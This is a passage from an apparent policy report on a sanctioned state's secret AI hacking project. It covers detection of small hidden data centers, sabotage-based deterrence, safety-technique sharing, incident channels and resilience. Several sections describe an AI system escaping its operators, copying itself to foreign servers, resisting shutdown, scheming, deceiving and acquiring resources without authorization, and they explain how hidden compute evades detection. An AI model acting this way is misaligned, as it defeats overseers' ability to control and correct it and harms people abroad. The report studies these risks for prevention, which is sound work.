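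These replies make a Bounded loss of control believable, but they do little to support a Strict one. For that, a weaker system would have to survive almost everywhere against better-equipped opponents, or find an attack that defenders could not stop, perhaps a biological one. If a state stole a leading developer's unreleased model, its system might be as capable as the best defending systems for a few months, although the defenders would still have far more chips.

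## Whether outsiders would detect the project

Other governments could step in before a system escaped only if they knew the project existed. Most research on finding hidden AI projects is about enforcing a future treaty, so it focuses on data centers big enough to train a frontier model. A project that altered a copied model might need only two servers, and most ways of finding AI chips work badly at that scale.

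| Method | What it can reveal | Does it need the state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade records | Who bought chips, and shipments that don't add up | No, since sellers and trading partners hold records too |
| Satellite images, including infrared | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | No |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail | Yes, unless they fly covertly |
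| Electricity records | Heavy use around the clock | Yes, because the utility must share its data |
| Informants and defectors | Almost anything, including the project's purpose | No |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Broken rules and inconsistent stories | Yes, to work well |
| Intercepted communications and hacking | Orders, purchases, network activity | No |

### Missing chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. The sites in Epoch AI's catalog of data centers house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. The catalog includes only large sites that public sources can confirm, so a more thorough search would find more of the chips.

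About 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner are in China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would be enough to fill 62,500 pairs of servers.

Trade records can expose large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But at $40,000 per chip, rounding these totals to the nearest $100 million could hide more than a thousand chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is also too broad to reveal 16 missing chips, since it ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6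 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

### What satellites look for

Analysts recognize data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-class chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they draw roughly 10 megawatts and usually need cooling towers or large chillers. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts.

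A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and nothing on the outside shows what it contains.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data center. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

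Infrared images could show that a plain-looking building gives off heat day and night, but not what is producing the heat. Resolution also matters. Each thermal pixel from the Landsat 8 satellite is 100 meters across and covers five times the area of a 10,000-chip building. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

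Outsiders can learn a good deal about a site once they know where it is. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that a known commercial site, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

### Three projects and the 10-megawatt threshold

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts an H100's power draw at about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a data center draws about twice its chips' rated power, gives a similar figure of 1.4 kilowatts. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, three possible projects compare with the satellite threshold as follows.

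| Project | Power | Compared with 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster of 100,000 chips | 160 megawatts | 16 times as much |
| 1,000 chips | 1.6 megawatts | About one-sixth |
| Two servers holding a copied model (16 chips) | 26 kilowatts | About 1/400 |

Only the training cluster would use more power than the threshold for reliable satellite detection. Even 10,000 AI workers would need only about half that much. A sanctioned state could therefore do everything short of training a new frontier model without building a site that satellites would reliably find.

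### Electricity records

An electric utility could find much smaller sites than a satellite can. Two servers use as much electricity as about 20 American households, and they may run all night, when most businesses use much less. Engineers measure how steady power use is with the load factor, average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while servers in constant use are close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that each averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. Servers that ran only during hacking operations would stand out less.

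British Columbia's electricity company, BC Hydro, has already found hidden users of about this size. Cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company compared the power flowing into parts of its grid with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A project could hide its electricity use by putting its servers behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use enough power to hide two servers. Someone who trained a large model across 130 of them would be fairly easy to catch, because fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites within two years. If a project had only one pair of servers at a single site, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 sites over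 the same period for the same chance of finding it.

Electricity records are the best physical means of finding a small site, but only if investigators can trust the utility's data. A rogue state would probably control its own utility, and it could also run the project on a private generator. Foreign governments could hardly use the records without hacking the utility.

### Why finding hidden chips fails first

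Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs. Inspectors have to make sure known chips are used within the rules, keep newly made chips from disappearing, and find chips that are already hidden.

Even if a dangerous project needs fewer chips, inspectors can still check each known chip and, as a last resort, cut a site's power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, their memory or the machines that print them.

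Finding hidden chips gets harder as projects shrink, because smaller sites have fewer distinctive features and more buildings resemble them. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other buildings use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the computing power needed for dangerous abilities falls.

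Even at the low end of Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need few enough to fall below the satellite detection threshold in a little over two years. A state that copies a finished model doesn't have to wait that long.

### Underwater and underground

A state that wanted a large cluster could try to hide it. Teague and colleagues examined whether someone could train a frontier model with 100,000 chips on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but that repairs would be a severe problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Technicians can't easily reach a loose cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

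Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat too widely for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers, but they would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting the project during construction. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can follow these ships using satellite radar and the ships' tracking signals.

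Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to choose an underwater site because there are easier places to hide. A state could put the chips in a mine or a dug-out cavity, give the site its own power supply and disguise the construction as mining. Staff could make repairs much as they would in an ordinary data center. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be simpler still. These sites may be easier to detect than an underwater one after they open, but they are much easier to build without attracting attention.

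Searching for underground sites can also produce false alarms. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found a large, empty tunnel complex.

### Informants and intercepted messages

People can explain what a building is for when satellite images don't show it. American officials said in 2008 that they had seen a suspicious building at Al Kibar, Syria, in satellite images but could not tell its purpose from the outside. Photographs of the interior later convinced them that it was a nuclear reactor.

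Large AI projects give spies many people to recruit. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). A project that only altered a copied model might employ 30 people. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of informing a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 76% with 287 people and 14% with 30. The 0.5% is invented, and the threat of prison could make the real figure much lower. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

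Intercepted communications would reveal little about training, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. A careful project could also keep its training computers offline, but the hacking system would have to be online, and its operators may be careless. Genians' study of Kimsuky's server logs is the best public example of outsiders detecting small-scale AI use by a sanctioned government, but it did not reveal a hidden data center.

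*Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 expert interviews, puts most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an AI agent away from its developer's servers would still have to contact one of them to do its reasoning. A state with its own copy of a model would not need to. The paper acknowledges that systems running entirely on local computers leave the fewest traces for outsiders to find.

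### Inspection by agreement

Researchers have designed much closer checks for countries that agree to inspection. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices attached to the network examine data passing between chips.
3. Sensors measure things such as power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for it.
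4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations independently.

The verification scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a project with two servers would fall outside it. Of the scheme's six layers, intelligence work is the most likely to succeed without the state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own inspectors, has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state can hide its activity from them.

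In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or future chips could prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response. They also warn that developers may be able to spread a training run across many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. They think verification is feasible, but only with great political will and some participation by the inspected countries.

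Baker and colleagues propose several overlapping checks, while Scher and Thiergart's scheme depends more on knowing where every chip is. A rogue state could refuse both, along with a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that sets its registration threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, about the size of the two servers. These schemes could still help indirectly, because chips would be harder to divert from countries that tracked theirs closely.

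### Knowing that control has been lost

A government could find the building that housed the project and still not know what its staff were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, underestimate this difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the plan's red lines are unclear and that governments could not monitor whether a rival had crossed them. Both criticisms concern competition between major powers, whose projects would probably be larger and easier to find than a rogue state's.

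*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a Cold War method for predicting attacks, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest danger and then look for them. The report proposes seven signs for AI. The last column below is an inference about a secret project abroad, which the report does not discuss.

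| Warning sign | What the AI system does | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its operators | Hardly ever |
| Deception | Gives people false beliefs | Only if it deceives people abroad |
| Manipulation | Exploits people, or works with other AI systems to gain access | Sometimes, if the targets are abroad |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown, correction or replacement | Only if it copies itself to foreign computers |
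| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or other resources beyond its limits | Often, if the resources are abroad |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues an unintended goal that it learned in training | Only through its effects |
| Drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or safe | Hardly ever |

Foreign companies would be most likely to notice unauthorized resource acquisition, because it can leave strange connections and data transfers on their computers. But if the attack came from a state known for hacking, they would probably assume someone had ordered it.

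Some attacks might look odd enough to raise suspicion. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* thought the best clues were a system doing far more than its task required, or using the skill of a state intelligence service for a trivial purpose. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description because its aim was trivial. These clues are still unproven as a detection method. A conflict between the state and its system might produce better evidence, such as an intercepted call in which an engineer reports a failed shutdown.

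Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases where one system shows at least three signs, or where incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed and attempts to correct the system don't work. An outsider could badly misjudge a secret project's level, because a system at level 5 might look like an ordinary state hacking operation.

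The report takes no position on the world's current level. It warns that deceptive AI could go unnoticed for longer in fragile and poorly resourced countries, where oversight is weak. A secret project with few independent checks would have the same weakness. According to the report, systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and they may act too quickly for people to contain them after the first warning.

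## Preventing the spread and limiting the damage

Governments and AI companies could try to keep frontier models from reaching a rogue state, threaten its project, make the project safer, learn of a failure sooner or prepare to withstand one. Each approach addresses a different step between the original research and the eventual damage, and other people usually bear most of the burden.

| Proposal | Link it acts on | Main cost |
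|---|---|---|
| Better security, fewer open releases, blocks on distillation | Access | Slower research, and more power for those who keep access |
| Threats of sabotage | Willingness and ability to build | Risk of war |
| Shared safety techniques | Missing precautions | Possible help to a rival's AI program |
| Emergency contact | Secrecy and harm abroad | Exposure of the state that reports |
| Resilience | Harm abroad | Expense across the whole economy |

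### Denying access

A state needs only one route to a model, so closing one of several may accomplish little. As an invented example, suppose a state has a 30% chance of stealing a suitable model and, independently, a 90% chance of finding one to download. Its chance of getting a model is 93%. Better security that halved the risk of theft would lower this only to 91.5%. Ending open releases would lower it to 30%, and doing both would lower it to 15%.

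Security matters much more if the only models capable enough to be dangerous are unreleased. A state would then have to steal one, so halving the risk of theft would nearly halve the danger.

Blocking distillation would do less to stop an isolated state, which can train on the outputs of open-weight models instead. It might help indirectly, because Chinese companies might publish weaker open models if they learned less from American ones. Experts disagree about how much these companies depend on distillation. Blocking also affects honest customers, since a company that secretly degrades its answers to suspected copiers will sometimes do so to a researcher who just asks a lot of questions.

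### Secrecy and openness

Limits on publication and open release also hinder safety work, because outside researchers learn a great deal from models whose internals they can examine. Redwood Research used open-weight models to study how training encourages cheating, and Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack on its servers. Google's warning about penalizing a model's written reasoning can help other developers only because Google published it.

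A company could publish its safety lessons and keep its training methods secret. This works well for a lesson that takes a few sentences, like Google's, but badly when other researchers need the details of the training to check the result, because those details may also help them build a stronger model. A company can instead let approved researchers study a model on its own servers. This avoids handing out files that might leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did, but it lets the company choose who scrutinizes its work.

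Secrecy also concentrates power. If a handful of companies and governments have the only advanced models, everyone else has to trust them, and fewer people can notice their mistakes. To limit this problem, Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict only AI that rogue actors could turn into weapons of mass destruction or use against critical infrastructure, so most models could stay open. Someone would still have to decide which models were too dangerous, and a leading developer could use the rule to shut out competitors.

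Ending open releases could delay an isolated state much longer than it would delay well-equipped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The companies may lose only months, but a state with a hundredth of a leader's compute and no new models to download might need 13 to 50 months to catch up by itself.

That delay would depend on the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. The American government isn't pressing for a ban either. It defended open-weight models in July 2026.

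Delaying the model by even a few months can be valuable, but only if defenders use the time to secure computers before it comes out. If organizations halved the number of vulnerable computers every month, a four-month delay would cut 10,000 targets to 625.

### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring states with threats as well as denying them access to the technology. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it finishes. The others don't need to know whether the state will keep control of its AI, because they would be in danger either way.

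The rivals would start by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it covertly, for instance by blackmailing an employee into tampering with the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the developers might not notice the interference. If covert methods failed, the rivals could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's power or cooling. They could escalate further by bombing the data center or threatening targets unrelated to AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary.

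The threat of attack deters a state only if rivals can see its project, can disable it, and are willing to do so. The state must also know which actions would provoke an attack and have something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers already meet these conditions, because a frontier data center is huge and exposed. Building one deep underground could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long, which would give rivals years to interfere.

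*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to maintain the standoff. It recommends that they agree not to fortify data centers, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. It also recommends that they build data centers away from cities and make clear which kinds of project would provoke which kinds of attack, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

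### Critics of MAIM and the reply

AI Frontiers and MIRI have questioned whether a government could tell that a rival had crossed a red line. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Security good enough to stop the best state hackers would protect a model from a rogue state, but it would also shut out the governments meant to enforce MAIM. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage would work repeatedly against the same project, and whether governments could develop the methods in time.

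*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over an AI race but shares some of these worries. AI-assisted surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, governments could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable."

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. The original paper argues that a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and that a single national project to build superintelligence would invite attack. It also proposes a partial answer to the visibility problem. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections, because they can show that its data centers are harmless. AI inspectors might one day check code on site and report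 only whether the project had broken the rules.

That reply is reasonable for the United States and China, which have large, visible data centers and a lot to lose, but it doesn't help much with a state whose project fits in an office building.

### Deterrence against a hidden or desperate state

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that MAIM requires limiting destabilizing AI to "rational actors." To deal with rogue regimes, they rely on controls over chips and model weights rather than threats of sabotage. But even a rational government can be hard to deter.

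The two governments described earlier both value success at 1 and disaster at 0, but the secure one values its present situation at 0.8 and the desperate one at 0.1. If being caught meant disaster and the project would otherwise succeed, the secure government would hold back once the chance of being caught passed 20%, and the desperate one only once it passed 90%. For a project with two servers, the real chance might be only a few percent.

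Sabotage that destroyed only the servers would set the state back only slightly, since they cost about $640,000. The state could buy more and reload the model from a backup, because the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, takes years to replace, and Syria never rebuilt the one at Al Kibar after Israel bombed it in September 2007.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm as a precedent, but its results are less encouraging. It destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, according to most outside estimates, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The worm also spread to computers far from its target.

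North Korea's nuclear weapons present another difficulty. A government considering an air strike on a North Korean data center would have to weigh an uncertain danger from AI against a familiar one from missiles.

Sabotage could make a loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning data and corrupting model weights, which might weaken any effects of honesty training that the copied model still had. Engineers who blamed foreign hackers for every malfunction could miss one that came from the system itself. Fear of an attack would give the state another reason to hurry and to hide its work.

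Threats may be more useful against the outsiders a project depends on than against the rogue state itself. A foreign data center that rents chips to a front company, or a government that lends its computers to a sanctioned neighbor, usually has more to lose.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

If other governments can't stop a project, they might still want it to be run safely. The usual precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, partly because allied troops had close access to the weapons.

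Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorized one. They revealed the general idea but not the designs. In December 1962, for example, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks, though it is unclear how much the American disclosures contributed.

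The United States was more guarded with Pakistan. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

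The administration decided not to share the locks themselves because officials worried that doing so could break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reveal how American weapons worked. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons, and said they had developed their own locks.

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, attributes this mixed record partly to the complexity of the technology. Governments can pass on a basic idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex device requires scientists from both countries to work together and trust each other. A sanctioned state has few such relationships. It could use a published warning about training, but it would probably suspect that monitoring software from an American company was spyware. That suspicion would be reasonable if the United States were also threatening to sabotage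 its AI projects.

Rulers also had a selfish reason to want the locks, which gave them more control over their own officers. Many AI precautions protect against technical faults that a ruler may not worry about. Foreign experts might be more persuasive if they described monitoring as a way to make sure the system obeyed orders.

### Safety techniques that make AI more capable

Some AI safety techniques make a system more useful, unlike a lock on a bomb, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Giving these techniques to a rival could therefore strengthen its AI program. The table gives rough judgments because nobody has measured most of these effects.

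| Technique | What it does for safety | What it does for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Not penalizing written reasoning | Keeps warning signs visible | Very little |
| Sandboxes and limited permissions | Restrict what the system can reach | Very little |
| Monitoring the system's actions | Catches unauthorized behavior | Lets operators trust it with more work |
| Graders that are hard to fool | Discourage cheating | Train the system to complete more tasks properly |
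| Training on people's judgments | Can teach honesty and refusal | Makes the system much more helpful |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Warn of danger | Show the builders which abilities to improve |

Sharing the first two is easy to justify, but sharing the next two is harder. An AI trained to hack with a grader it can't fool is less likely to learn to cheat, but it will also be better at hacking. For the last two, a company could share the general method and withhold the training data or the most sensitive test questions.

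Sharing safety techniques can also persuade a state to start an AI project it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a project has a 30% risk of disaster, and shared techniques would cut the risk to 15%. A desperate government that would accept a 90% risk goes ahead either way, so sharing halves the danger. A secure government that accepts up to 20% goes ahead only if it has the techniques, so sharing raises the risk from its project from zero to 15%. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when a project is already under way or its government is determined to start one.

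The United States and China plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The arrangement includes no sanctioned state. Developers could still reach engineers in such states by publishing simple warnings, which would cost almost nothing to translate into Korean and Persian.

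### Why a state might report a failure

Suppose a state's hacking system has escaped its operators' control and copies are running in foreign data centers. The state can't shut those copies down, but the companies that own the data centers can. The state could help them by saying which accounts the system has used and how it usually breaks into networks. A prompt warning might also convince other governments, before they retaliate, that the attacks were not deliberate.

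In return, the state would have to admit to having a secret project and perhaps to stealing the model. It could face new sanctions, and other governments might assume it was lying. A state would be more likely to call if it had a promise of technical help and some assurance about how others would use the information.

In September 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted one convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents and another on providing assistance. But the duty to notify covers mainly civilian facilities and other specified activities, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. A state whose military hacking unit ran a secret AI project would probably want the same exemption.

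### The US-China channel

The only government channel announced for AI incidents is between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, in talks that did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

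Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By November 17 the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

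Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In early December, there was still no public sign that the incident channel was working.

The September agreement does not provide a communication line for a rogue state, and existing diplomatic contacts would be a poor substitute in an emergency. The United States, for example, has no embassy in Pyongyang and has often passed messages through North Korea's mission to the United Nations in New York. North Korea stopped answering routine calls on its lines with South Korea in April 2023.

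The US-China channel might still help if a third country's system escaped. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China discovers that another country's advanced AI has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond together. Without a quick way to talk, each could suspect the other of the attack.

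### Making the channel work

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel bilateral, voluntary and limited to technical information about incidents, and using it regularly outside emergencies. Limiting it to two countries makes agreement easier but excludes the rogue state, which would know the most about a failure within its borders. As a compromise, a neutral country could pass on reports from governments outside the channel.

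Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the two countries' military talks on maritime safety as a model. They argue that such talks can last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. But politics can easily interrupt such contacts. China canceled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

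*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping the US-China AI dialogue a modest exchange between technical experts and senior officials. To avoid a stalemate, the talks would exclude export controls and policy on open models. That makes progress more likely, but it also means the talks would not address open models, which are the easiest way for a rogue state to get a capable model.

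Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that the Hugging Face attack had made regular contact between the U.S. and Chinese governments more important. It noted that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. A broader agreement seems unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

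### Building resilience

A country can protect itself from an escaped AI system without finding the project that built it or persuading that project's government to contact other countries. Hospitals can keep offline backups and practice working without computers, software companies can fix flaws faster, and cloud providers can check who is renting their chips. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if no AI system ever escapes.

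In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that still work when alignment and nonproliferation fail. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes a similar argument.

How neglected resilience is depends on what counts as resilience spending. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI." But the $25 billion commitment the foundation announced in October 2025 included medical research, so the share for resilience may be much smaller. Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in the claim that resilience is neglected, since they made it while launching a nonprofit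 to work on resilience. Still, even $25 billion would not pay for much of the work if every hospital, bank and power company needed new defenses.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts protective measures into those that avoid a harm, defend against it, or remedy it afterward. If an AI hacking system escaped, for example, a cloud provider's identity checks might keep it from renting chips, a software update might keep it out of a hospital's computers, and a backup might restore the records it deleted.

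Good backups can greatly reduce the damage from an attack by speeding up recovery. Suppose an attack gets through to 10,000 organizations. If each needs 14 days to recover, they lose 140,000 working days in total. Good backups that cut recovery to two days would reduce the loss to 20,000.

### WannaCry and a system that adapts

In May 2017, a computer worm called WannaCry infected machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. The worm spread using attack code that the NSA had developed and someone had stolen and published a month earlier. As in the rogue-state scenario, an isolated country appears to have built on a more advanced developer's work and caused damage far beyond its borders.

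Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so organizations that installed updates promptly were largely safe. A British security researcher stopped the main outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading, which turned out to act as an off switch.

WannaCry did not adapt after a researcher halted its spread. An AI agent might notice that one method had stopped working and look for another, or delete the backups before attacking anything else. Resilience planners usually assume that the damage will stop before recovery begins. If the agent is still active, a hospital that restores its records may lose them again the next day. Defenders would also have to find and shut down the computers it was using.

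Kapoor and colleagues don't offer resilience as a replacement for alignment, and they take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. An escaped system with the same weakness might struggle to plan a long campaign. But it's easy to check whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is closer to the tasks AI agents do well.

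Better backups and faster updates would be most useful against the limited failures that an altered copy of a current model could cause. They would do much less against a system that outpaced every attempt to remove it. Nothing could restore the lives lost in a biological attack, but preparation could limit the number of deaths. Companies that make DNA to order already screen for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder for a person or an AI system to obtain them.
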